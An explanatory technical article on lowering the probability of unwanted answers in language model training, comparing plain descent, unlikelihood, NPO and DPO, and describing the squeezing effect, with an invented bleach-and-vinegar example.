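# Training language models on negative examples they would not generate themselves

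## Why train a model on bad answers it would not write?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Most of its training raises the probability of text that people want more of. Training on negative examples instead lowers the probability of responses that developers do not want. Often the model itself wrote these responses, but they can also come from a person, another model or a script, and then the model may have been very unlikely to produce them. The case for making such responses even less likely is that rare failures can still occur when a model answers millions of questions.

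### From tokens to the probability of an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and any text that already follows it, the network computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The token probabilities are all positive and sum to one, so one can fall only if at least one other rises. To write a response, a sampler draws a token from this distribution and appends it to the text. The network then computes the distribution for the next token.

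The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it:

π(y | x) = π(y_1 | x) · π(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · π(y_n | x, y_1 … y_{n−1})

These products become tiny very quickly, so practitioners add logarithms instead. The sum is the log-probability of the response.

The formula does not require the model to have written y. Anyone can supply a finished text and compute the probability of each token given the supplied text before it. This is called teacher forcing. Supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary way of teaching a model from example answers, uses it to raise the log-probability of each example. Ren and Sutherland (2025) point out in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a chosen and a rejected response, computes its terms in the same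 way. Training can therefore lower the probability of a text that the model has never produced.

A negative example is on-policy, or the model's own, if developers sample it from the model during training, and off-policy, or external, if it comes from elsewhere. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) sort training methods by whether they sample from the current model and by whether they train it to make any responses less likely. Standard reinforcement learning does both. DPO on a fixed dataset does only the second, and external negatives usually enter training this way.

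### What sampling misses

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scorer rates them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The REINFORCE rule multiplies the gradient of each sampled response's log-probability by its normalised score, which lowers the probability of responses that score below average. Averaged over many samples, the direct push against a bad response scales with how often the model writes it.

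*Where RL Breaks* (Wang and Chen, 2026) uses a method that draws a group of responses to each prompt, five in most of its runs, and compares each response's score with the group's average. If all the scores are equal, the group contributes nothing to the update. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open family of models, describes a recipe that discards such groups. A failure that appears in none of the responses gets no penalty from that group.

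Suppose a model produces a particular failure, in any wording, with probability p of one in a million per response. The chance that the failure appears at least once in N independent responses is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 9.5% for 100,000 responses. In about nine out of ten training runs of that size, the failure never appears, so nothing penalises it directly. It takes about 693,000 responses to have a 50% chance of seeing the failure at least once, and about three million to have a 95% chance. A deployed model that writes a hundred million responses would produce the failure about a hundred times.

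Rare outputs are also hard to measure by sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often random inputs make a small model output a particular token, for tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They needed about 4.3 billion random inputs per model and input type to establish the true probabilities. They note that when the probability is far below 1/n, n samples almost always contain no instance of the output, so the result cannot distinguish 10^−10 from 10^−20. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that low-probability events can eventually become certain when models are used at large scale.

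The calculation does assume that every response carries the same risk, which is generous. An average of one in a million is also what results if one prompt in 500,000 triggers the failure half the time. Wu and Hilton stress that inputs which are rare in training may become common in deployment, through a change in circumstances or because an attacker looks for them. (Failures that stay hidden until a particular cue appears are the extreme case.)

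Reinforcement learning can make bad answers less likely even if the model never samples them, because raising the probability of good answers lowers the probability of everything else. But this doesn't target any particular bad answer. If developers supply a bad answer themselves, they don't have to wait for the model to produce it. They can train the model on it a thousand times in an afternoon, as long as someone has thought of it first.

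A fixed dataset can also miss common failures. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes a bad response that the model gives almost every time but that the dataset happens not to contain. Training on the dataset never penalises this response directly, however long it runs, while sampling from the model would reveal it almost at once. External negatives therefore seem most useful for failures that people can foresee and that sampling is unlikely to produce.

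### Where the bad answers come from

A good answer to the question "Can I mix bleach and vinegar to clean the bath?" is "No. The mixture releases chlorine gas." The bad answers below are invented.

A person might write, "Yeah, go for it, my nan did it every Sunday, just crack a window." The content is wrong, and the voice is unlike a typical assistant's. Human text can be improbable to a model even when the content is fine. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) says that human-written refusals, considered as training targets, had high perplexity under its model. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token; higher means less expected.) Training towards them also made the model refuse too much and forget other skills, so the developers had it write its own refusals. The case shows how improbable human wording can be to a model, but the refusals were chosen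 answers, so it doesn't show what happens when training makes such wording less likely.

Another model, usually a weaker one, might write, "Bleach is a cleaner and vinegar is a cleaner, so together they are a good cleaner." *Olmo 3* uses a weaker model's answers on a large scale. Its developers took chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and rejected answers from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. Further fine-tuning on the strong model's answers alone had made their model worse, but the contrast with weak answers gave a useful signal. They picked the rejected answers for being bad, not for being improbable under Olmo. Plenty of a small model's text may be quite likely under a larger one, so an answer is not necessarily one the model "would not generate" just because another model wrote it.

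Developers can also ask the same model to misbehave. If told to be a careless assistant, it might answer, "Yes, combine them in equal parts for extra cleaning power." In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) generated pairs of answers from two prompts that differed as little as possible, for instance only in the words "harmless" and "harmful", and labelled the answer to the harmless prompt as better. They used the pairs to train a separate preference model, which scored the main model's own samples, so the bad answers affected the main model only indirectly. In *Just Say What You Want* (2024), the current model writes a deliberately low-scoring answer, which is used directly as the rejected response. Such an answer counts as an external negative if training scores it given only the plain question, because the model may be very unlikely to write it without the instruction that produced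 it.

The last common source is a correct answer with an error inserted, such as "No. The mixture releases oxygen gas." A script can insert some of these errors. *PORT* (2024) describes changing digits in correct reasoning steps and using the results as rejected answers. DPO on these pairs improved the Falcon2-11B model's score on a test of school mathematics by a relative 7.77%, but had no benefit on a science test. For subtler errors, developers have a language model edit the answer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports this for multimodal training data, alongside "more on-policy" negatives taken from generations the developers had not selected. *SeaPO* (2025) includes one prompt template for rewriting an answer to contain a named error and another for checking that the error is there.

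### Improbable answers and improbable tokens

A corrupted answer may be improbable because of a single word, with everything around it perfectly ordinary. The same is true of many answers that seem alien as a whole. Here is "Yes, it is safe." as a reply to the bleach question, with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability, given the question and the tokens before it | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
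| Yes | 0.000003 | −12.72 |
| , | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| it | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| is | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| safe | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| . | 0.7 | −0.36 |
| Whole answer | about 0.0000011 | −13.73 |

The answer has a probability of about one in a million, almost entirely because the model is so unlikely to start with "Yes". After "Yes", the rest follows 36% of the time, so it makes little sense to say that the model "would not write" the last five tokens.

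If each of an answer's twenty tokens has a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about one in a million, even though it is entirely normal output. Any long answer is improbable word for word. So a low total log-probability is not enough to identify a negative example as foreign to the model. We also need to look at the average per token and where the low values fall.

Some recent work on sampling supports the idea that a failure can be unlikely at the start of an answer but become likely once the answer has started to go wrong. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate how often rare failures occur by repeatedly shifting their sampling towards partly written answers that appear closer to failure. They report that this is more efficient and reliable than plain sampling, which would be hard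 to achieve if every partly written answer were equally likely to end in failure. Wang and Chen found a related pattern in common failures. When a small model's solutions to school mathematics problems contained certain phrases, such as "Let's recheck", 24% ended correctly, compared with 44% of the rest. Wang and Chen describe these phrases as signs that a solution is going wrong, not as the cause.

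Teacher forcing trains the model at these positions. When developers train against "Yes, it is safe.", the loss covers both "Yes", which was already improbable, and "safe" after "Yes, it is", which was likely. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, calls the prompt plus the text so far a "state" and distinguishes training in states taken from a dataset from training in states the model reaches by itself. External negatives train the model in states from a dataset. This covers states that sampling would miss, but the model rarely reaches them, so whether the training is worthwhile depends on how it changes the model's behavior in other states.

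The developers wanted the model to tell fewer people that mixing bleach and vinegar is safe, but the training example was only one wording of that advice. "Sure, go ahead" and "Absolutely, just rinse afterwards" are separate strings with separate probabilities, and lowering one probability does not guarantee that the other will fall.

Training on a bad answer can also change the model's other responses, because the same parameters produce them all. Ren and Sutherland study how a single update changes a model's predictions on other inputs and other responses. In their example, training a network to read handwritten digits on images of a 4 also raises its confidence in 9, because the two look alike. Nie's experiments suggest that such side effects can be large or negligible. An aggressive fine-tuning run on dataset text left a small model with 83% of its original performance on two unrelated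 tests, while a mild run caused no loss. Those runs used only one model and trained it on good answers. Training against a bad answer could also make the model less likely to give the same answer where it is appropriate, such as "Yes, it is safe" in reply to someone who asks about mixing vinegar and baking soda.

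## How do the training losses lower the probability of a bad answer?

Training makes a bad answer less likely by minimising a loss, a number that depends on the probabilities the model gives to the answer's tokens. At each step the optimiser computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Four such losses are plain descent on the log-probability, unlikelihood, negative preference optimization (NPO) and DPO. Each acts on the bad answer through the gradient of its log-probability, multiplied by a different coefficient. For an answer that the model would almost never write, some of these coefficients keep their full size and others are almost zero.

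### The four gradients

Take a single unwanted token with probability p. The simplest way to make it less likely is to minimise its log-probability:

L = log p, so ∇L = ∇ log p

Researchers use this loss for unlearning, making a model forget part of its training data. They call it gradient ascent because it increases the ordinary training loss, −log p. The coefficient is always 1. If training could change the logits directly, a step of size η would lower the unwanted token's logit by η(1 − p) and raise the logit of every other token j by η·p_j. When p is tiny, 1 − p is almost 1, so the step lowers an improbable token's logit more than a likely one's. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, make the same point with a simple classifier, where the gradient keeps its size even after the model has practically stopped predicting the label. The loss also has no minimum,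 since log p can fall without limit.

Unlikelihood replaces log p with −log(1 − p). The derivative of −log(1 − p) with respect to p is 1/(1 − p), and the gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p. Multiplying them gives

∇L = p/(1 − p) · ∇ log p

At p = 0.5 the coefficient is 1, and unlikelihood matches plain descent. At p = 0.9 it is 9, so unlikelihood pushes nine times as hard. At p = 0.001 it is 0.001001, so unlikelihood pushes about a thousandth as hard. Unlikelihood lowers the token's own logit by ηp, while plain descent lowers it by η(1 − p).

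NPO and DPO work with the probability of a whole answer, π(y | x), and compare it with π_ref(y | x), the probability under a reference model. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the DPO loss for a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l as

L = −log σ(β·M)

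M = log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and β is a positive constant. The margin is the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and M is how much wider the margin is than under the reference model. The gradient is

∇L = −β·σ(−βM) · [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

When training starts, the model and the reference are identical, so M = 0, σ(0) = 1/2 and the coefficient is β/2. This starting value does not depend on the rejected answer's own probability, so an answer with a probability of one in a billion starts with the same coefficient as an answer with a probability of one half. The loss also stays the same if both log-probabilities shift by the same amount, as Guo, Li and Chen (2025) point out in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*.

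Zhang and colleagues obtained NPO by removing the chosen answer from DPO:

L = (2/β) · log(1 + [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]^β)

∇L = W · ∇ log π(y | x), where W = 2π^β/(π^β + π_ref^β)

NPO's starting coefficient also doesn't depend on the answer's probability. When π = π_ref, W is exactly 1, so NPO begins as plain descent and weakens only as the answer becomes less likely than it was at the start. DPO starts at β/2 and NPO at 1 only because the NPO loss includes the factor 2/β. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes plain descent.

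| Loss | Coefficient on the bad text's ∇ log-probability | At the start, p = 0.5 | At the start, p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain descent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlikelihood | p/(1 − p) | 1 | 0.001 |
| NPO | 2π^β/(π^β + π_ref^β) | 1 | 1 |
| DPO with β = 0.1 | β·σ(−βM) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The absolute sizes in different rows are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues note that AdamW, the optimiser they used, is scale-invariant. It divides each parameter's update by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients, so multiplying a whole loss by 0.05 makes little difference. AdamW would likewise scale unlikelihood's tiny gradients back up if every token in the training run were equally improbable. But a real batch also contains likely tokens, whose much larger gradients set the scale. The important comparison is between tokens in the same run, where unlikelihood gives an improbable token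 a tiny share of the update.

### How quickly each push weakens

Suppose that an unwanted token starts at p = 0.001, that nearly all the remaining probability belongs to one other token, and that each step changes the logits directly with a step size of 0.01. Under plain descent, the token's log-probability then falls by about 0.02 per step. Under unlikelihood it falls by about 0.02·p, which means that 1/p grows by 0.02 per step. The number of steps follows from these rates:

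| Loss | Steps to halve the probability | Steps to cut it to a thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| Plain descent | 35 | 345 |
| NPO with β = 0.1 | 35 | about 420 |
| NPO with β = 1 | 42 | about 25,000 |
| Unlikelihood | about 50,000 | about 50 million |

Unlikelihood weakens when the token's probability is low, whereas NPO weakens when the probability is low compared with its starting value. With β = 0.1, NPO hardly weakens over the first thousandfold fall. DPO also weakens slowly. At the same β, the ratio between the chosen and the rejected answer's probabilities has to grow by a factor of about six trillion before the coefficient drops to a tenth of its initial value. For answers of 100 tokens, that is a change of about 0.3 per token in the log of that ratio. The push on each token therefore weakens sooner in long answers than in short ones.

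*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's stability to its loss having a lower bound. A lower bound can't fully explain how a loss treats improbable text, since unlikelihood and DPO have one too, and all three behave differently in the calculations above. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) gives more weight to the changing coefficient and presents NPO as a stabilised form of gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for logistic regression. The parameters' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO, so they still drift without limit, but far more slowly.

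Their experiments on a language model show why the speed matters. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on invented biographies of 200 authors and then trained it to forget some of them. When the task was to forget 1% of the data, plain descent gave its best forgetting at the sixth step, after which the results deteriorated drastically. General ability dropped quickly too, and the model's output became gibberish. When the task was to forget 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the other biographies achieved meaningful forgetting while largely preserving the model's other abilities. (The test of forgetting was whether the model resembled one that had never trained on the deleted biographies.)

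Neither result is about text that was improbable from the beginning. GPT-4 had written the biographies, so they were external negatives in the sense that another model was the author, but Llama had just trained on them for five epochs and could reproduce them readily. They became improbable only as the unlearning went on. The collapse is thus evidence about continuing plain descent after a text has become improbable. Starting with an improbable text might be similar, since the gradient has about the same size in both cases, but the experiments did not test it. (What happens to the probability that the text loses is the subject of the next section.)

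Rafailov and colleagues found something similar when they removed DPO's changing coefficient. This leaves ordinary training on the chosen answer plus plain descent on the rejected one, which they report can make the model degenerate. Their experiments also include a baseline called "Unlikelihood", which they describe as maximising the probability of the chosen answer and minimising that of the rejected one. That description could refer to either plain descent or −log(1 − p). DPO clearly outperformed the baseline in their test on film reviews, but this is evidence about −log(1 − p) only if they used that formula, which would need checking.

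### What happens to the bleach answer

The coefficients have an odd effect on the answer "Yes, it is safe." to the question about mixing bleach and vinegar. In the invented probabilities given earlier, "Yes" was extremely improbable, but every later token was likely given the tokens before it. Under teacher forcing, a token-level loss sums a separate term for each position. The table shows one large step with each loss, using a step size of 1 on the logits and, for simplicity, only one alternative token at each position.

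| Token | Probability before | After plain descent | After unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.000003 | 0.0000004 | 0.000003 |
| , | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| it | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| safe | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| . | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Everything after "Yes" | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.026 |
| Whole answer | 1 in 920,000 | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 13 million |

Both losses make the whole answer more than ten times less likely, and a developer who monitored only its total log-probability would see almost the same result, but the reductions come from different tokens. Plain descent mostly lowers the probability of "Yes", which becomes about seven times less likely. Unlikelihood leaves the probability of "Yes" unchanged to within a few parts in a million, and its entire reduction comes from the tokens that follow.

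After plain descent, the model rarely starts an answer with "Yes". Other answers that start the same way, such as "Yes, go ahead", also become rarer, even though they never appeared in training. If the model does start with "Yes", it still finishes the bad sentence 23% of the time.

After unlikelihood training, the model starts with "Yes" just as often as before, about three times in a million, but then completes this particular sentence only 2.6% of the time. This helps when someone else supplies the opening, such as an attacker who starts the reply with "Yes," and lets the model continue. It helps ordinary users much less, because the model almost never starts with "Yes" on its own. The probability that the word "it" loses after "Yes," goes to other continuations. If that probability goes to "you can mix them", the new answer is no safer than the old one.

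These figures are calculated from invented numbers, and they cover only the loss's direct effect at each position, not its side effects on other text through shared parameters. Still, they suggest that when a bad answer is improbable because of its opening, the unlikelihood loss mostly trains the model to recover from a bad start.

If developers instead applied unlikelihood to the whole answer, with the loss −log(1 − π(y | x)), all six tokens would have the same coefficient, about 0.0000011, and almost nothing would change. NPO also uses the whole answer's probability, but it measures that probability relative to the reference model's, so its first step is the same as plain descent.

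DPO also trains on a chosen answer, such as "No. The mixture releases chlorine gas." Both answers' first tokens follow the same prompt, so the model has a single set of probabilities for them, and their gradients mostly cancel. DPO then pushes the logit of "No" up and the logit of "Yes" down, each with strength β/2, and doesn't directly push any other logit. After the first token the contexts differ, and DPO pushes down the rest of the rejected answer in the same proportions as plain descent. "Yes" therefore gets the strongest push of any token in the rejected answer, even though it is the least likely.

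The same cancellation matters when the rejected answer is a correct answer with an error inserted. If the chosen answer is "No. The mixture releases chlorine gas." and the rejected one is "No. The mixture releases oxygen gas.", the two are identical up to "releases", so DPO's gradients for those words cancel exactly. The training signal starts at "chlorine" and "oxygen" and includes "gas", because that word follows different words in the two answers. Plain descent or unlikelihood on the rejected answer alone would also lower the probability of the correct opening, and unlikelihood would push hardest on the words the model was most confident about.

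### Unlikelihood training and the problem of repetition

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced the unlikelihood loss in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* to stop language models from repeating themselves. Models of the time tended to get stuck in loops, and one continuation in the paper is little more than "We're going to crash" over and over. The researchers trained a 16-layer model on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They then had it continue passages using greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. On average, 43% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

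They blamed the ordinary training loss, which rewards the model for giving the correct next token a high probability but depends little on which wrong token ranks highest. To fix this, they added the unlikelihood loss for a set of unwanted tokens, which they call negative candidates, and scaled it by a weight α. They chose the candidates in two ways.

The token-level version uses human text. At each position, the negative candidates are all the earlier tokens in the passage except the one that comes next, so no one has to label anything. The set can contain hundreds of tokens, but most of them are harmless because the model was already unlikely to generate them at that point.

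When a word's probability p is close to zero, the factor p/(1 − p) nearly removes that word from the update, which is then concentrated on the few words that the model is likely to repeat. Plain descent on the same set would push hardest on the improbable words, which need it least.

The sequence-level version works on the model's own output. The model reads 50 tokens of human text and writes 100 more by greedy decoding, and the candidates are the tokens in its continuation that belong to a repeated sequence. Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned the model for 1,500 updates, using the sequence-level loss for about half of them and the loss from the original training for the rest. The table gives their results on test passages. Beam search is a decoding method that keeps several partial continuations and looks for the most probable one overall.

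| Training | Repeated four-word sequences, greedy | Repeated four-word sequences, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |

The corresponding figure for human text was 0.6%. Welleck and colleagues report a 97% reduction in repetition, but this compares beam search after training with greedy decoding before it. With greedy decoding in both cases, the reduction is 87%, and perplexity rose by only about one point. The method also worked on GPT-2, a model from OpenAI, where it reduced repetition from 50.6% to 4.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same articles reduced it only to 46.0%, although it gave a better perplexity (15.82 against 18.49).

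Human judges broadly agreed with the automatic measures. Crowdworkers preferred the model trained with both kinds of unlikelihood to the ordinary model in 82% of comparisons. It won 59% of their comparisons with nucleus sampling, which reduces repetition by choosing randomly among the likelier tokens, but this result was not statistically significant. A small group of language researchers preferred it to nucleus sampling in 30 of 36 comparisons. The token-level version alone won 57% of only 30 comparisons with the ordinary model.

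The sequence-level version did better than the token-level version with far fewer unlikelihood updates. Welleck and colleagues had expected training on human text to have limits, because it never includes contexts that contain the model's own output. The two versions also differ in how they pick candidates and when they are used, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using external negatives rather than the model's own. But the stronger results come from tokens that the model rated most probable at the time, and p/(1 − p) tends to be large for those tokens.

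In a further experiment, Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10% of the tokens in the model's continuations instead of targeting repeats. Repetition under greedy decoding on the validation passages still fell from 42.9% to 25.3%. When they penalised 90% of the tokens, it was 43.4%. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from lowering the probability of the model's most likely tokens, whether or not they are repeats.

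### When unlikelihood raises the wrong tokens

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, found two faults in the token-level version. It raises the logits of irrelevant tokens, which are neither the correct next token nor negative candidates. It can also raise the logit of a negative candidate, which it is supposed to lower.

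The second fault arises because each candidate has its own loss term, and every term pushes up all the tokens except its own. For a candidate a with probability p_a, the gradient with respect to its logit is

p_a · (1 − Σ_b p_b/(1 − p_b))

where the sum runs over the other candidates b. If the sum is greater than 1, the gradient is negative and a step of descent raises the logit. Suppose there are two candidates with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6, and one irrelevant token with a probability of 0.3. For the first candidate the sum is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. After a step of size 1 on the logits, the likelier candidate falls from 0.60 to 0.37, but the less likely one rises from 0.10 to 0.11 and the irrelevant token rises from 0.30 to 0.52.

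The first fault is less damaging than it may sound. Plain descent raises the other logits too, and unlikelihood training also includes the ordinary loss on the correct token, which pushes irrelevant tokens down. Welleck and colleagues had already shown that, with a single candidate and α = 1, the net push on an irrelevant token is upward only if the candidate's probability is above 0.5. For a candidate at p = 0.001, the upward push is about a thousandth of the downward one. Both faults are therefore problems with likely tokens, and they hardly matter when the negative candidates are all improbable, because unlikelihood then barely changes anything.

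To avoid the faults, Jiang and colleagues proposed a contrastive token loss, which compares the logit of the correct token with the logits of the candidates and does not affect the other logits. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikitext-103 with each loss. With greedy decoding, 50.9% of four-token sequences were repeats after ordinary training, 33.9% after token-level unlikelihood, 14.4% after token-level and sequence-level unlikelihood together, and 0.8% after the contrastive loss. In human text, 1.1% were repeats.

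The gap between the last two methods may overstate the advantage of the contrastive loss. Jiang and colleagues trained the combined unlikelihood model with a learning rate ten times lower than the others, because at the higher rate it repeated less but often wrote ungrammatical strings of tokens. Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, had reduced repetition to about 5.6% on the same small GPT-2 with sequence-level unlikelihood, and to between 0.5% and 0.9% when they added reinforcement learning with a reward for not repeating. Their set-up differed in several ways, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. The contrastive loss also raised perplexity on short passages from 25.95 to 64.01. Human judges had no significant preference between the contrastive and combined unlikelihood models on continuations without heavy repetition.

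The contrastive loss also helps explain why DPO pushes so hard on improbable answers. With one correct token and one candidate, it is the DPO loss for one-token answers with β = 1 and no reference model. Its push on the candidate's logit is p_neg/(p_neg + p_pos), where p_neg is the candidate's probability and p_pos is the correct token's. If the candidate "Yes" has a probability of 0.000003 and the correct token "No" has 0.95, the push is about 0.000003, almost the same as under unlikelihood. DPO with β = 1 would start with a push of 0.5. Comparing a bad answer with a good one is therefore not enough to produce a strong push when the model already makes the good answer far more probable. DPO uses the reference model to subtract that margin, so it starts every pair as though the two answers were equally probable.

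## What happens when an already improbable answer is pushed down further?

When training takes probability from one token, other tokens have to gain it. Ren and Sutherland found that if the unwanted token was already improbable, pushing it down further moves probability towards the most likely token and away from almost all the others, including good ones. They call this the squeezing effect. It matters most for plain descent, NPO and DPO, which start by pushing at full strength however improbable the answer is.

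### A four-word example

Suppose a reply to the question about bleach and vinegar must start with one of four words: "No", "Never", "Don't" or "Yes". Developers take one step of plain gradient descent on the log-probability of "Yes", with a step size of 1 on the logits. The step lowers the logit of "Yes" by 1 − p, where p is the probability of "Yes", and raises the logit of every other word by that word's probability. The table shows the result for a model that hardly ever starts with "Yes" and for one that does so half the time.

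| First word | "Yes" is rare: before | After | "Yes" is common: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.90 | 0.955 | 0.45 | 0.665 |
| Never | 0.07 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Don't | 0.029 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Yes | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.50 | 0.286 |

When "Yes" is rare, pushing it down raises the probability of "No" by 0.055, though "Yes" had a probability of only 0.001 to begin with. The rest comes from "Never" and "Don't", which are both good ways to start the answer. "Never" alone loses 0.038. When "Yes" is common, it loses 0.214, nearly all of which goes to "No", and the probabilities of "Never" and "Don't" hardly change.

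"Never" can lose probability even when its logit rises, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. When "Yes" is rare, the step raises the logit of "No" by 0.90 and that of "Never" by 0.07, so the logit of "Never" drops by 0.83 relative to that of "No". It also drops relative to "No" when "Yes" is common, but then "Yes" loses so much probability that the probability of "Never" stays roughly the same.

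For a small step of size η against a target word a, the log-probability of any other word j changes by

η · (p_j + p_a − Σ_k p_k²)

Another word therefore gains probability only if its current probability is above Σ_k p_k² − p_a. The sum measures how concentrated the distribution is, and equals 1 if a single word has all the probability. The threshold is thus higher when the distribution is more concentrated and lower when the target is more likely. When "Yes" is rare, the threshold is 0.81 and only "No" is above it. When "Yes" is common, the threshold is below zero, so every other word gains at first. The slight losses in the table appear because the step is large.

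The effect also occurs with small steps. Once one word has nearly all the probability, the log-probabilities of the other unlikely words fall half as fast as the target's. If developers used many small steps to reduce the probability of "Yes" from one in a thousand to one in a million, "Never" and "Don't" would each become more than 25 times less likely too.

How much harm this does depends on the model's most likely word. Here that word is "No", so squeezing makes the model less varied but no less safe. If it were "Sure", developers who pushed down "Yes" would mostly be training the model to say "Sure". Ren and Sutherland note more generally that the most likely tokens need not form a good answer, so pushing down an unlikely answer can reinforce the model's existing tendencies.

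Unlikelihood largely avoids squeezing here, but only because it hardly trains on a word as improbable as "Yes".

### What is proved and what is only a trend

Ren and Sutherland's proofs cover a softmax classifier with fixed input features and one trained output layer. Training this layer is equivalent to changing the logits directly, with a step size that also depends on the size of the features. They prove that a single step against a class lowers its probability and raises the probability of the most likely other class. This happens because only the target class's logit falls, and the logit of the most likely other class rises the most, so that class becomes more probable relative to every other class.

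The remaining classes have no such guarantee. Ren and Sutherland describe trends in which likelier classes tend to gain probability and less likely ones tend to lose it. The squeezing gets worse as the distribution becomes more concentrated, the target less likely or the step larger. Their claim that every class except the most likely one loses probability relies on an approximation for very concentrated distributions. If all classes start out equally likely, the others instead gain equal shares of the probability the target loses.

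Ren and Sutherland illustrated this with a classifier with 50 classes. In one simulation, classes 5 to 11 were fairly likely and the rest were improbable. Pushing down class 11, the most likely, moved its probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the others almost unchanged. Pushing down class 42, which had a probability of about one in 100,000, greatly increased the probability of class 11 and reduced that of every other class, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was more pronounced with 1,000 classes, though they suspect that a larger effective step size was partly responsible. Language models have even more options, since they choose among tens of thousands of tokens.

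DPO is more complicated because it also raises the probability of the chosen answer. When the preceding text is the same in both answers, the upward and downward pushes cancel for every token except the chosen and rejected ones, and probability moves to the chosen token whether or not it was already the most likely. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to dominate when the preceding texts differ.

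Suppose the preferred answer is "No. The mixture releases chlorine gas." and the rejected answer is "Yes, it is safe." The only very improbable token in the rejected answer is "Yes", at the one position where the two answers share their context. The later tokens are likely given the words before them, so pushing them down resembles the case in which "Yes" is common. DPO should therefore cause little squeezing here, even though the rejected answer has a probability of about one in a million.

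An answer that is strange throughout, such as the one about the nan who did it every Sunday, should cause more damage. But the direct damage would occur after words like "my nan did it", which the model rarely writes. Ordinary answers would be harmed only through the shared parameters, and the classifier proofs don't establish by how much.

### Where the probability went in real models

Ren and Sutherland tested their account on Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and on Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They randomly drew 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, so the rejected answers were external negatives. For 500 of the training prompts, they regularly measured the log-probability of several kinds of response: the chosen and rejected answers, rephrasings of both (which help show whether training affects more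 than the exact wording), good answers to other questions, unrelated English sentences and random strings of words.

DPO kept widening the margin between chosen and rejected answers, but all the tracked responses, including the chosen answers, ended up less likely. Since probabilities sum to one, other responses had to become more likely. Ren and Sutherland therefore measured what they call the greedy response. Its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO, whereas ordinary fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers only from about −130 to −90.

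To measure the greedy response, the researchers supplied the chosen answer up to each position and recorded the log-probability of the next token that was most likely at the time. Each of these tokens might make sense in its position, but the model didn't write them as a text, and together they need not form a sentence. The rise from −113 to −63 shows that the model's predictions became much more concentrated, as squeezing should cause. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this also explains why models trained for too long with DPO sometimes repeat the same phrases.

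The evidence that improbable negatives in particular are the cause is less direct. Ren and Sutherland describe the rejected answers as "probably" in a region of low probability, and their main curves average over whole answers. They report that the probability of the tracked responses fell faster during DPO if the model had first been fine-tuned for longer on the chosen answers (none, one or ten epochs). They attribute this to longer fine-tuning leaving the rejected answers less likely. But longer fine-tuning also concentrates the model's predictions, which would increase squeezing by itself, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

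### Making the bad answer more likely first

If improbable negatives cause the trouble, one remedy is to make them more probable before pushing them down. Ren and Sutherland tried this by fine-tuning a model on both the chosen and the rejected answers, then running DPO as usual. This experiment is the closest their study comes to testing the explanation directly.

The curves changed as predicted. During DPO, other responses lost probability more slowly than in the standard procedure. The greedy response's log-probability dropped sharply at the start, because DPO was now pushing down likely tokens, and it ended lower.

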